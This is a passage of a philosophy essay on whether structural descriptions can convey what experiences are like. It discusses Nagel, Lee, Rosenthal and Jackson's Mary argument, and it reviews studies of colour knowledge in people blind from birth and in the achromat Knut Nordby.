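A woman blind from birth who hears these figures can find the gap as quickly as the man can, and can say that the missing shade belongs one JND from S3 and one from S5. She has the same structural information as he does, but she cannot imagine the shade, and he probably can. The only relevant difference is that he has seen S3 and S5 and can use them as reference qualities, whereas for her they are only names.

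Both the number and the arrangement of the reference qualities matter. If the colours formed an ordinary three-dimensional space, an unknown colour's distances to four known colours would fix its place, provided the four did not all lie in one plane. Its distances to three known colours that were not all in one line would leave at most two possible places, which would be mirror images of each other.

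A man who had only ever seen greys would know many colours, but they would all lie on one line from black to white. If a speaker told him how far a certain red is from each grey, he could work out how bright the red is and how far it lies from the line. He could not tell in which direction it lies, because a whole circle of colours, including a green and a blue, has the same distances. The real colour space is less regular than this, so a complete map might let him narrow the circle down to a single place, but he would still have no idea what any hue looks like. He would understand the red's brightness from his own experience, but Lee's extrapolation could not take him further, because it works only along dimensions for which he already has phenomenal concepts.

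Even someone with good colour vision might be unable to imagine a missing colour if the gap were wide. Hume removed a single shade, and it is much less clear that a man who had never seen any blue could imagine it from green and violet. Hume does not say how wide a gap the imagination can bridge. It would also be hard to test whether the man had really imagined the missing shade. If he later picked it out from a set of samples, he might have done so only by looking for the one halfway between S3 and S5.

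### Describing a quality by comparison

The missing shade is the best case for Rosenthal's claim that comparisons make it easy to describe a quality to someone who has never had it. He identifies each quality by its nearest neighbours, and Hume's man has seen the nearest neighbours of the missing shade. But such a comparison only works if the listener already knows what the shade is being compared with. The man can use the description "one JND from S3" because he has seen S3, but the blind woman has seen neither S3 nor the missing shade.

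The speaker could describe blue to her using qualities she does know, for instance by saying that the blues run from deep to light as notes run from low to high. But any sense with a graded series would work equally well, so she cannot learn anything specific to blue from the comparison.

Rosenthal's comparison with the yellows of lemons and canaries has the same limit. Someone who has never seen either yellow could repeat the comparison accurately but would not learn from it how the colour looks. Such descriptions work because speaker and listener share reference qualities, so they do not show that relations alone are enough to convey a quality.

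### Purely structural facts

Lee's argument concerns what a listener can understand of a description without any reference qualities. He defines a *structural fact* about experience as a fact only about whether something is a conscious experience and what structure it has. He doubts that anyone can define structure in simpler terms, but as a rule of thumb he counts as structural whatever a formal model, such as a mathematical space, can capture completely. For instance, one experience may be part of another, or twice as great as another along some dimension, and the similarities among a set of experiences may fit a particular system of distances.

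"Orange is more similar to red than to green" is not purely structural, because it contains colour names. Lee calls such facts impure. Removing the names leaves the claim that there are three experiences, the first more similar to the second than to the third.

Experience has more structure than quality spaces represent. Lee and Fink, in *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, mention that vision is less precise away from the centre of the visual field, that pains come in different magnitudes, and that time seems to flow continuously. Someone who has always been able to see might still learn something about her own sight by finding out whether her visual field has two dimensions or three. Nagel hoped that an objective phenomenology would teach people about their own experience in this way.

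Some truths about the structure of experiences do not help us understand them, because they leave open what the experiences are like. For example, every experience is identical to itself, but nobody learns anything about pain from hearing this.

Lee argues that structural facts are objective because understanding them takes only two kinds of concept, both available from any point of view. One is the concept of experience. It is the most general phenomenal concept, so a creature could in principle acquire it by abstracting from any experience, and every point of view includes some experience.

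The other concepts needed are structural ones, such as number, part and magnitude. Mathematics and physics, the standard examples of objective subjects, also use them. Lee argues that a creature can acquire a structural concept without having an experience with that structure, since people understand what an imaginary number or a trillion-dimensional space is, although their experiences may have no such structure. Describing experience also doesn't seem to require special structural concepts. Physicists can ask whether time is continuous and psychologists can ask whether experienced time is, and "continuous" means the same in both questions.

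If this is right, Nagel was wrong to say that a creature can understand an ascription of experience only if it is similar enough to the subject to take up the subject's point of view. That may be true of ascriptions of particular qualities, but not of ascriptions of structure. Lee's account also helps with the objection that Nagel has nowhere to draw the line between subjective and objective facts. Lee accepts that a fact is more objective the more points of view it can be understood from. But he places structural facts at the objective end of the scale, in a definite class of facts that can be understood without any particular kind of experience.

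### Detail without loss of objectivity

Lee thinks that the vaguer a description of an experience is, the more creatures can understand it, but that this probably holds only for facts about qualities and not for facts about structure. Only creatures that see colours can understand what it is like to see scarlet, but many more can understand what it is like to perceive something. Nagel's schematic conception of sonar fits this pattern, since it consists of general types such as perception, pain and hunger.

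He imagines an alien species with two families of experience. One has the same structure as human colour experience, which forms a bounded, asymmetrical, three-dimensional space. The other forms an unbounded, symmetrical, seven-dimensional space. Very few possible experiences have the second structure, so the description is highly specific, yet a human can understand it as easily as an alien can. A human's conception of the alien's experience can therefore become very detailed without the human having to share any more of the alien's point of view.

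Nothing in the human point of view limits how fully humans could understand the structure of sonar experience. But Lee says that anyone who learned about the aliens' two families of experience would still not know the qualities of those experiences.

Lee argues that structural facts are about what an experience is like, since people can learn them by introspection and they follow from a complete description of what the experience is like. Much of what physicists discover likewise concerns the structure of matter, he says, and it would be absurd to conclude that they discover hardly any physical facts. He grants that no set of structural facts fully describes an experience, but adds that a list of its qualities would not either, because it would leave out how they are arranged.

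The comparison with physics supports Lee only if structural claims about experience are as informative as structural claims about matter. Physicists connect their equations to measurements, which keeps their claims from being empty in the way Newman found Russell's theory to be. Lee's quality spaces depend on similarity instead, so his argument requires that outsiders can understand what it is for unfamiliar experiences to be similar.

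### Whether an outsider understands phenomenal similarity

Lee concedes that some concepts that sound structural, such as "redder than" and "phenomenally continuous", are partly qualitative and probably subjective. Phenomenal similarity, or similarity in what two experiences are like, seems to be another. Yet quality spaces, one of his best examples of objective structure, map this kind of similarity.

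Treating similarity as a purely formal relation is one way out, but Newman's objection then applies again, because we would learn from a quality space only that *some* relation among the experiences has the given distances. Adding that the items are experiences hardly helps, since one can assign the distances 3, 4 and 5 to any three experiences.

If similarity instead means resemblance in what experiences are like, the description has substantial content, but the listener needs the concept of such resemblance. Humans can form it from many experiences of their own. Orange resembles red, one note resembles the next, and lukewarm water resembles warm water. Since the relation occurs in several human senses, human listeners can reasonably suppose that it does not belong to any one of them and could also hold in a sense they lack.

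Lee's claim, however, covers every possible point of view, including that of a creature whose only experience is a single unchanging hum. The creature could presumably acquire the concept of experience, as Lee requires, but it would never have had two different experiences to compare. Lee could say that it might acquire the concept of similarity without such experiences, as people acquire the concept of a trillion-dimensional space. Or he could claim only that creatures whose experiences have at least two different qualities can understand phenomenal similarity. This claim would be only slightly weaker, since it would still cover humans, bats and probably octopuses.

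Rosenthal accepts Lee's conclusion that structural relations are objective in Nagel's sense, but he has a more serious worry. He doubts that people understand relative similarity in general, even for colours as familiar as red, turquoise and forest green. If a person cannot say what would make one colour she sees closer to another, she probably does not understand what would make one sonar quality closer to another for a bat.

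Rosenthal's alternative is to count just noticeable differences (JNDs). Humans can easily understand the claim that a bat can only just tell two echoes apart, whatever the echoes are like for the bat. But this claim is about what the bat can do, and Lee regards facts about behaviour and function as objective without being facts about experience. So humans clearly understand Rosenthal's relation, but it is disputable whether it is part of what the experience is like. Phenomenal similarity certainly is, though it is less clear how well outsiders understand it. A researcher could combine the advantages of both if distances in JNDs always matched distances in experience, but can only ask people, not bats, whether they do.

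### What understanding leaves unknown

Physical facts do not seem to let anyone work out what an experience is like, a difficulty philosophers call the *explanatory gap*. Lee argues that structural facts about experience face the same difficulty, even though he holds that they are as objective as physical facts. A structural fact about experience implies that there is an experience, and a complete physical description of a creature does not settle whether it is conscious.

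Lee thinks the gap would remain even if researchers knew which creatures were conscious. Suppose they know every physical fact about a creature and know that it has experiences, but nothing more about what these are like. Its experiences might vary along a single dimension and have no parts, or vary along ten dimensions and have many parts. He says that one hypothesis may be more plausible, but the physical facts do not logically exclude either.

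Lee concludes that learning about the structure of experience may require much the same methods as learning about its qualities. Researchers have to infer the best explanation of what a creature does, combine first-person and third-person evidence, and find principles that connect physical facts with experience. Rosenthal offers one such principle, that stimuli a perceiver can tell apart must produce different qualities. If he is right, and the creature can distinguish stimuli in ten independent ways, its qualities cannot all lie along one dimension. Researchers who accept the principle could therefore choose between the two hypotheses, though the explanatory gap remains because the physical facts do not entail the principle. They would still have to show that the qualities were conscious, since Rosenthal thinks qualities can occur unconsciously.

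### Bîclea's doubts

In *The difficulties of developing an objective phenomenology*, Mihai Alexandru Bîclea doubts that anyone can yet carry out Nagel's project, but he thinks experiences can be partly described. People can say that a rose smells more like a violet than like a lemon, and someone who describes the red of an apple may remind a listener of the same red in a rose. Bîclea allows that an approximate match might be enough for communication.

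Bîclea calls a quality *second-order inaccessible* when only its owner has access to it, and he thinks this is true of all qualities. On his view, a speaker and a listener can never find out whether they are thinking of the same shade, so the inventors of Nagel's new language would lack the feedback they need to test and refine it.

Bîclea's objection concerns knowledge, so it does not show that structural facts are impossible to understand. It also applies to two people with normal colour vision, yet Nagel thought that one such person could know what quality another's experience has. Anyone who accepts the objection must therefore reject Nagel's view as well as objective phenomenology.

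People can also check a structural claim without comparing their qualities one by one. If two people disagree about whether orange lies between red and yellow, they can find this out by comparing their judgements. Kawakita and colleagues compared whole colour maps in this way. Bîclea's objection is stronger against the idea that a description could convey the quality itself. A sighted speaker can find out whether a blind friend has understood the order of the colours, but it is hard to see how either could tell whether the friend had also grasped how a colour looks.

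Bîclea also worries about *first-order inaccessible* qualities, which even their owner cannot think about or introspect. He borrows the philosopher David Armstrong's example of a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" and realises that he has been driving for some time without being aware of it. The driver must have registered the bends and the other traffic, because he did not crash. Bîclea infers that the driver had qualities he could not access at the time, and suggests that other qualities might be permanently hidden. Someone who could not think about a quality could not invent a concept to explain it to others.

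If there was nothing it was like for the driver to see the road, his case falls outside what Nagel's objective phenomenology is meant to describe. If there was something it was like, he could not report it, but an experimenter might still learn about it from which bends and signs he responded to. Rosenthal studies unconscious qualities in this way. Hidden qualities are therefore mainly a problem for researchers who rely on introspection, and Bîclea himself suggests they may be a reason to adopt a more relational approach.

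## What people blind from birth know about colour

Someone blind from birth who learns about colours is in much the same position as a zoologist who learns about bat sonar. She has many experiences, but none of colour to serve as a reference quality, and she depends on other people to tell her how colours are related. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much people blind from birth know about these relations.

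### Nine colour names

*Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names* (Marmor, 1978) describes an early test by Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper. They asked people how similar the colours were in each of the 36 pairs formed from nine colour names (red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet). Multidimensional scaling of the answers from 14 sighted adults arranged the colours in a circle, in the order of the spectrum. The answers from six adults blind from birth produced only two loose clusters, one of warm colours and one of cool ones, and the six differed a good deal from one another.

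Marmor ran a similar test with 48 students: 16 diagnosed as totally blind by the age of six months, 16 who had lost their sight at about 15, and 16 who could see. Each student ranked 36 pairs of colours from most to least similar by sorting cards in print or braille. Marmor told them to count two colours as similar if they blend into each other, as white blends through grey into black.

This time the students blind from birth produced a circle too. It differed from the sighted circle only in that gold had changed places with yellow, and purple with violet. But a scaling program will produce some arrangement from almost any answers, so it matters how well the circle fitted them. Marmor calculated how much of the variation in the rankings each group's circle accounted for:

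| Group | Whole group | Best-fitting student | Worst-fitting student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 79% | 87% | 66% |
| Lost sight later | 72% | 79% | 38% |
| Blind from birth | 44% | 83% | 8% |

The circle accounted for more than half of the variation in rankings for every sighted student and for seven of the 16 students blind from birth. Among those 16, the best fit was about as good as the best sighted student's, while the worst was close to zero. Blindness may not explain all of this spread. In all three groups, students who scored higher on a verbal intelligence test fitted their group's circle better, so some may have been better at ranking 36 pairs consistently.

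A student who had memorised the order of the rainbow could have worked out many of the answers. Five of the students blind from birth said they had used a rainbow, the spectrum or a colour wheel. Ten said they had not thought of these, and their circle was no worse. The rainbow would have misled them about red and violet, which are at its opposite ends but close together on the circle. Few of the blind students had learned about colours in lessons. They mostly mentioned chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress for sighted people.

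### Colours by name and colours by sight

Shepard and Cooper's later, larger comparison, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), included people with three types of colour blindness. Given only the colour names, everyone with any colour vision produced the normal circle. When participants looked at the colours themselves, the circle stayed the same for people with normal vision but collapsed along the red–green dimension for the colour-blind.

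A colour-blind man may judge red and green to be very different when he reads their names and similar when he sees them. He has learned from other people about a relation that his own colour qualities do not have, and learning it has not changed how the colours look to him.

All the totally blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some ranked the names much as colour-blind participants did. Marmor's result was more favourable. She had suggested that the earlier test's six participants were too few to show the full range of blind people's knowledge, and that their ages might matter if blind people keep learning about colours for many years.

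One of Shepard and Cooper's participants was a rod monochromat, a person who sees light and dark but no hue because their eyes work almost entirely with rods, the receptors for dim light. This person's ranking of the colour names was fairly close to normal. Someone can apparently learn roughly the right colour circle without ever having seen a hue, though a single case cannot show how common this is.

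More recent research also finds that blind people know a good deal about how colours relate to one another, but that their judgements vary more than sighted people's. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites 2018 work by Armin Saysani, Michael Corballis and Paul Corballis as evidence that blind and sighted adults share knowledge of how colours resemble one another. In 2021 Saysani's team asked 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to rate nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, by Van Paridon and Lupyan, reanalyses these ratings. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the blind participants agreed with one another at 0.35 and the sighted at 0.49, but the two groups' ratings were very similar.

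Blind and sighted people also make similar comparisons between the senses. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), blind participants matched tones of different pitch to colour names much as sighted ones did, except that they did not distinguish red from green. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Locke's blind man, who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet, therefore seems less foolish than Locke made him out to be, since sighted people make such matches too and a blind person can learn which ones. But red and green are nearly opposite each other on the colour circle, so if they sound alike to the blind participants, that is a substantial gap in their matches.

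### The colours of animals

Someone can know how colours are related without knowing which things have them. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The correlation between the groups in how often they put any two animals together was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people consistently made a pile of white animals (polar bear, sheep, swan) and a pile of pink ones (pig, flamingo), but the blind group made no such piles.

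Kim and colleagues expected that if blind people mainly remember what sighted people tell them, colour would be the easiest of the three features to learn. Sighted participants described their colour piles in one or two words and largely agreed on them, whereas their descriptions of shape were long and varied. Since blind people knew least about colour, the researchers concluded that they mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Some of their answers support this. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said, correctly, that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, although most sighted participants said that sharks have skin. This kind of inference works badly for colour, because animals as different as swans, sheep and polar bears are all white.

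*Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) objected that people may not mention a colour even when it is easy to describe. In 750 million words of film and television subtitles, the colour mentioned most often was not the usual one for 23 of the 30 animals. Speakers mention white elephants because most elephants are grey. Only a quarter of mentions of an animal's colour gave the usual colour. Blind people who relied entirely on descriptions would therefore also get animal colours wrong, so the study's results for animal colours cannot show whether blind people rely on description or inference. The paper added that people also have to learn what kinds of animal there are, probably from language, which makes description and inference hard to separate.

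Kim and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out a third explanation, which they trace to Locke. A blind person can connect the word "round" with round things she has touched, but she can connect "white" only with other words, so the fact that polar bears are white may be harder for her to remember. This would explain why the results for shape and colour differed so much, and it is what one would expect if reference qualities matter.

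*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they did not use colour when they sorted the same items into groups.

### What colours are for

Marina Bedny's research group has since studied what people born blind understand about why things have colours. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), they understand as well as sighted people do that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), the paper on this research, also reports that blind participants drew similar conclusions about objects that were new to them. Hauptman and colleagues report that blind and sighted people both think two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour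 than two cars are. In one of the Bedny group's studies, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while every sighted participant did. So blind people may have only patchy knowledge of what colour things are and still understand very well why things have colours.

Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects would probably have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Individual blind participants' answers correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, while other sighted people's answers correlated at 0.72. When explaining their answers about fairy-tale books, a sighted participant mentioned the ones at home, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's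 attention.

These findings show that blind people can infer facts about colour, and the premises for those inferences almost always come from language. Van Paridon and Lupyan studied how language might supply them by training a statistical model on American fiction. The model represents each word by the words that tend to occur around it. Its associations partly predicted how both blind and sighted people had rated colours on scales such as cold to hot. The predictions barely changed when the researchers removed from the training text every sentence that contained both a colour word and the relevant adjective, but weakened considerably when they removed sentences with linking words, such as "ice" for blue and cold.

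The amount of text removed doesn't seem to explain the result. The first change removed 1 per cent of the text and the second 31 per cent, but a third removed 80 per cent and did less damage than removing the linking words. Fiction evidently contains a lot of information about colours that nobody states outright. Blind people could therefore learn a lot about colour without anyone explaining it to them, though this doesn't prove that they learn it in the same way as the model.

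### A vision scientist who saw no colours

Knut Nordby was born in Oslo in 1942 with total colour blindness (complete achromatopsia). As far as anyone could determine, he had no working cones. He became a vision researcher and described how he saw the world and how he coped in *Vision in a Complete Achromat*. He is perhaps the nearest real counterpart to Jackson's Mary, although, unlike her, he did not know everything about colour vision and could never come to see colour.

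His knowledge helped him a great deal. As a boy he memorised the colours of his clothes and worked out rules, for instance that very dark glass is usually cobalt blue and slightly lighter glass is usually bottle green. With these he persuaded some people that he could see colours. At about 14 he looked at a tablecloth through a red plastic salad bowl and noticed that its pattern turned nearly white. He realised that a few coloured filters might let him identify any colour. He also knew that two colours that look the same grey in daylight may look different under a lamp. All of these methods turn a difference of hue into a difference between greys. Without such help he could not tell hues apart. Two colleagues spent a day testing whether he could guess the hue of a light by any trick he liked, and he did no better than chance.

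Nordby says that he had a thorough theoretical knowledge of the physics of colours and of the receptors in the eye, but that none of it could help him "to understand the true nature of colours". He had also learned from the history of art what colours have meant to people and how painters have used them, but that did not help either.

This testimony is valuable but less decisive than it sounds. None of the subjects Nordby lists (physics, physiology and art history) gives a full account of how colours resemble one another. A defender of quality spaces can therefore agree that physics does not convey what red is like and say that Nordby studied the wrong subject. He also could not compare his conception of colour with the experience of seeing it. He knew that other people could do things he could not, and inferred that they knew something about colour that he had failed to grasp. The inference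 is plausible, but how people interpret it will depend on their theory of what he lacked.

Nordby thought the barrier was lower for people with normal vision trying to imagine his sight than for him trying to imagine colours. They can get a first idea of what he saw from a black-and-white film, he says, because they see greys as well as colours. They then have to allow for his blurred detail and extreme sensitivity to light. Nordby had no such starting point for imagining colours, and even his greys could mislead him. Red looked nearly black to him in the brightest light, so a description of red as a fairly light colour would have contradicted his experience of red things.

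### Whether they know what red is like

People blind from birth can learn the colour circle without having colour experiences, and the question is whether they then know what such experiences are like. There is a case that they do not, even when they know the structure well. The best-fitting blind student in Marmor's study had a circle much like a sighted person's, but sighted people do not generally think that she therefore knows how red looks. *Non-visual colour*, an interview study of blind people and one achromat, found that all of them knew about colours in detail and had opinions and preferences about them. But those who had lost their colour vision could remember colours and even visualise them, while colour was more abstract to those who had never had colour vision.

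The neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza and his colleagues scanned blind and sighted volunteers while they answered questions about things like rainbows and colours. Caramazza told the *Harvard Gazette* (2019) that in people born blind, the brain responded to red in the same areas as it did to justice. He says that blind people know what red means in the way that anyone comes to know what justice means. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes him as saying that scientists do not know how to test whether their private experience of red differs.

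The scans show how people born blind store what they know about red, but not what that knowledge is missing. Justice has no appearance, so someone who understands it only abstractly is missing nothing. Anyone who thinks red is different has to explain why, and if the explanation is that red has a quality beyond its relations, the scans do not show that it does.

Defenders of quality spaces can reply to all this evidence, with good reason, that none of these people had anything like a complete description. Marmor's students ranked nine colours, and even Kawakita and colleagues' much larger map is coarse compared with the distinctions a sighted person can make. Most of the blind students' maps were also less regular than a sighted person's. If a rough map conveys only a rough idea of red, it is no surprise that people with a rough map say colour is abstract to them.

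Marmor's nine names also omit the most informative part of the structure. If nine colours were spaced evenly around a circle, one could turn the circle to any of nine positions and also flip it over. These 18 arrangements would all have the same distances between colours, so the distances would not show which place was red. The real circle is less even, but some of the unevenness that Clark relied on, such as yellow's closeness to white, involves colours that are not on the circle, and Marmor used white, grey and black only to explain the task. Her blind students could tell red from green on the circle by the names and by what they had heard about tomatoes and grass.

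To test this reply, someone would have to teach a person blind from birth a detailed map of the colours, including the light and dark ones, and see what she then understands. No one has yet done this, and it is not obvious what would count as success. Marmor thought that blind people who recovered their sight could not point to the things that colour names refer to. That is probably true of someone who knows only a rough circle. Someone who had learned the full map might do better, because she could look at many coloured samples, notice which ones resembled each other and by how much, and work out which had to be red. But Kawakita and colleagues' program did much the same when it matched maps without labels. If she got the names right, it would confirm that the map was detailed enough to identify red, but it would not show whether she had known, before she opened her eyes, how red would look.

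## Whether what is left out is a fact, a concept or an ability

Suppose someone blind from birth learns the complete map of the colours, then gains her sight and finds that she still had something to learn about red. Some philosophers say that she learns a fact. Others say that she already knew the fact and gains only a new concept of it, or that she gains abilities, such as being able to picture red. The answer affects what to say about bats, because humans might lack a fact about sonar experience or only a way of thinking about it. Most of the arguments concern Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who knows everything physical about colour vision but has never seen a colour.

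### Fred and Mary

Before his Mary example in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagines a man named Fred who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups, and makes the same two groups again after the tomatoes are shuffled out of his sight. Fred says that the groups differ in colour as much as yellow differs from blue, and physiologists find that his visual system separates two sets of wavelengths in the red part of the spectrum. Jackson concludes that Fred sees at least one colour that nobody else sees, and that no physical information about Fred tells other people what it looks like. If surgeons could transplant Fred's visual system into someone else after his death, people would expect to find out, so they cannot have known before.

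Fred's case is also a good test of Rosenthal's claim that unfamiliar qualities are easy to describe by comparison. In Fred's map, chains of JNDs connect the new colour to colours that everyone knows, so a researcher could say exactly how far it is from yellow, blue and orange. No such chain connects sonar to a human sense, so nobody could describe sonar this way. But if the new colour lies in a direction that other people's colour space lacks, they still could not learn from the distances what it looks like.

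Mary has ordinary eyes. She has studied vision from a black-and-white room, using a black-and-white television, and has learned everything physical about what happens when people see tomatoes or the sky. Jackson's sense of "physical" includes the functional role of a state, which covers its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. He thinks it obvious that Mary will learn something when she leaves the room. In *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), he sets out the argument like this:

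1. Before she leaves, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, since leaving the room teaches her something new about them.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account omits.

The words "other people" are essential. A physicalist can easily accept that Mary learns about her own new experiences after she leaves, since they did not exist before. It is harder for a physicalist to accept that she also learns what other people's experiences had been like all along.

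Mary would know the complete quality space for colour. Facts about which stimuli people can tell apart are physical in Jackson's sense, so she knows every just-noticeable difference. Marmor's blind students had nothing like this knowledge, and unlike Mary they had no greys to use as reference qualities. Anyone who thinks the relations exhaust a quality must therefore deny that Mary learns anything about other people. This denial is less absurd than it sounds, because nobody has met a person with complete knowledge. Daniel Dennett thinks readers underestimate what Mary could work out.

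Jackson allows that descriptions can convey something about qualities. The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that Jackson's argument would also refute dualism, since Mary would still learn something when she left the room even if a dualist had lectured her about qualia on her television. Jackson replied that the lectures could tell her some things about qualia, for instance that the quality of seeing yellow differs from that of seeing blue nearly as much as white differs from black. He saw no reason to think they could tell her everything.

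### How Jackson separates his argument from Nagel's

Jackson says he is much indebted to Nagel, but he distinguishes their arguments in two ways. One is that he is asking about a single property of Fred's experience, not about what it is like to be Fred. People who learned what that property was would still not know what it is like to be Fred. Only Fred can know, of himself, that it is *he* who is seeing the colour. Others lack this knowledge whether or not physicalism is true, so this is no objection to physicalism.

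Nagel and Jackson also differ over imagination. Nagel writes as though the problem were how to get from familiar experiences to an unfamiliar one, as Hume's man does with the missing shade of blue. Jackson replies that physicalism makes no claim about how well people can imagine things. If physicalism were true, Mary would already know what seeing red is like, without needing to imagine it. "Imagination is a faculty that those who lack knowledge need to fall back on", he writes.

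Jackson's point about being Fred is not quite fair to Nagel, whose "point of view" is mostly a type that many individuals share. Hoerl thinks that Jackson abandons the idea of a point of view and replaces it with special properties of experience that only the subject can access. Nagel would not regard this as progress, because he thought it just as hard to see how a non-physical mind could have subjective properties as how a physical one could. Jackson himself notices that Nagel, by the end of his paper, is objecting to every theory that ignores points of view, including theories that accept qualia.

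Jackson's point about imagination is more useful because it makes the weakest part of Nagel's argument unnecessary, the claim that sonar feels unlike anything humans can experience. One need only claim that a zoologist with all the physical information about bats would still not know the quality of their sonar experience. But the story of Mary persuades readers partly because they have seen red and know what she will experience when she leaves her room. No reader knows what the zoologist would discover if she acquired sonar, so the claim that she would discover anything relies on the comparison with Mary.

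### A new fact

If Jackson's 1982 argument is sound, there is a fact about the bat that humans don't know, and more physics or physiology will not teach it to them. A lecture on the structure of sonar experience would tell them part of what they want to know, as the lecture on yellow and blue did for Mary. They could learn the rest only by having the experience.

The knowledge argument moves from Mary's ignorance to the falsity of physicalism in two steps. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* presents it, the first step is that no one can deduce certain truths about consciousness from the complete physical truth. The second is the inference that the physical truth does not determine them. Many physicalists accept the first step and reject the second, including those who say that Mary gains a concept.

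Jackson later rejected the first step too. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he compares experience with motion. Someone who knows where every object is at every time can deduce that things move, but only if motion is nothing more than being in different places at different times. Jackson thinks whether this is so depends on what the world is like, since there could be worlds where something else was a better candidate for motion. He came to think the same about qualia, and that in the actual world the redness of people's reds can in principle be deduced from enough physical information. In *Mind and Illusion*, he attributes the impression that it can't to a pervasive illusion, and bases his explanation on the view that sensory experiences represent how things are.

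If the later Jackson is right, a full enough physical account of a bat would let someone deduce the quality of its sonar experience. He says only that the deduction is possible in principle and does not give one even for red, so zoologists could not yet use his view to learn what sonar is like.

### A new concept

Nagel's sightless Martian lacks the human concept of lightning, but he is not ignorant of some extra event alongside the electrical discharge. Many physicalists say the same of Mary. They hold that seeing red is a brain process she already knew about, and that she gains a phenomenal concept of it when she leaves her room. Balog (2009) surveys this reply, called the phenomenal concept strategy, in *Phenomenal Concepts*.

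Jackson had anticipated a similar reply. He agreed that someone can know that *a* is F, and that *a* is the same thing as *b*, and still miss that *b* is F because she has not thought it through. He found it very hard to believe that Mary could find out about red just by making more inferences. But a person who lacks a concept cannot acquire it by reasoning harder with the concepts she has. So Jackson's answer works against physicalists who say that Mary overlooked something, but not against those who say that she lacked a concept.

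Physicalists then have to explain why Mary could not get the concept from her books. One explanation is that the experience is part of the concept. To write about the word "cat", a person puts the word itself in quotation marks. Similarly, someone who thinks about what seeing red is like might use an actual or imagined experience of red as part of her thought. Mary has no such experience. *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism* discusses Joseph Levine's description of a standard view of this sort, on which the physical structure that realises the concept contains an instance of the quality.

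Mary can think about the experience of seeing red when she is not having it. She might truly think, "I am not seeing red now, and I am not imagining it either." She could not think this truly if using the concept required having or imagining the experience, as David Papineau first held. He therefore dropped this requirement, though he can still say that she must have had the experience at some time.

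David Chalmers objects more generally that if the account is rich enough to explain what Mary gains, some crucial part of it will resist physical explanation. The quotation model is the physicalist's best answer, since there is nothing mysterious about one brain state containing another. It explains why Mary needs the experience, but it is less clear why containing a brain state should make her feel that she has discovered something about everyone else.

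Whether Mary learns a "new fact" also depends partly on how finely one counts facts. If one counts them as finely as Lee does in *Objective Phenomenology*, a new concept can bring a new fact even if physicalism is true. A physicalist who says that Mary learns no new fact means that her new thought is about something in the world that she already knew about. The real disagreement with the early Jackson is over whether the physical truth determines everything, and neither way of counting facts settles that.

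In the bat's case, this answer implies that the zoologist need not be ignorant of any event or property. She may know the bat's experience as a process in its brain and still be unable to think about it as the bat could, if bats think about their experiences at all. A description could not give her the concept she lacks, because it uses concepts the listener already has. Lee's extrapolation and recombination would help her only if sonar experience varied along dimensions she knew or consisted of parts she knew.

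### Ball's denial

Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, denies that any concept is available only to people who have had a certain experience. He relies on *externalism*, the view that what people's thoughts are about depends partly on things outside them, such as how others in their community use words. In Tyler Burge's famous example, a man wrongly believes he has arthritis in his thigh, when arthritis is a disease of the joints. He still has the concept of arthritis, because he accepts that his doctor is correcting him about the same disease he was worried about.

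Mary seems to be in a similar position. In her room she can say that ripe tomatoes give people experiences of red, and she can wonder what those experiences are like. When she leaves and says, "So that is what seeing red is like," she answers her own question, which suggests she had the same concept all along. If so, she cannot learn what red is like by gaining a concept. Ball thinks this undermines both the physicalist's reply and the knowledge argument.

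Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, replies that both survive with small changes, even if Ball is right about which concepts Mary has. The man with the bad thigh has the concept of arthritis but has not mastered it. In an abstract for a 2017 NYU conference, Alter applies this to Mary, who might have concepts of colour experiences in the room but would not master them until she left. Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, answers that this appeal to mastery fails and that no similar one is likely to succeed. Mastery may also mean different things for different concepts, since a doctor can tell the man in a sentence what arthritis is, but no sentence seems to give Mary what she lacks.

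Alter's reply is a good defence of the claim that experience affects what Mary can think. He still has to say what she masters, and a critic could suggest that this mastery consists in knowing a fact or having an ability.

Ball's argument is also harder to apply to the bat than to Mary. The man with the bad thigh defers to doctors, and Mary can defer to people who see colours, but a zoologist has nobody to defer to because no speaker has bat sonar. Ball could rely instead on the idea that people can think about a thing by being in contact with it, as they thought about gold before anyone knew its chemistry. A zoologist who talks about "the experience a bat has when it hears an echo" might then already have the right concept. She would still not know what the experience is like, and Ball would have to explain this without saying that she lacks a concept.

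### Abilities

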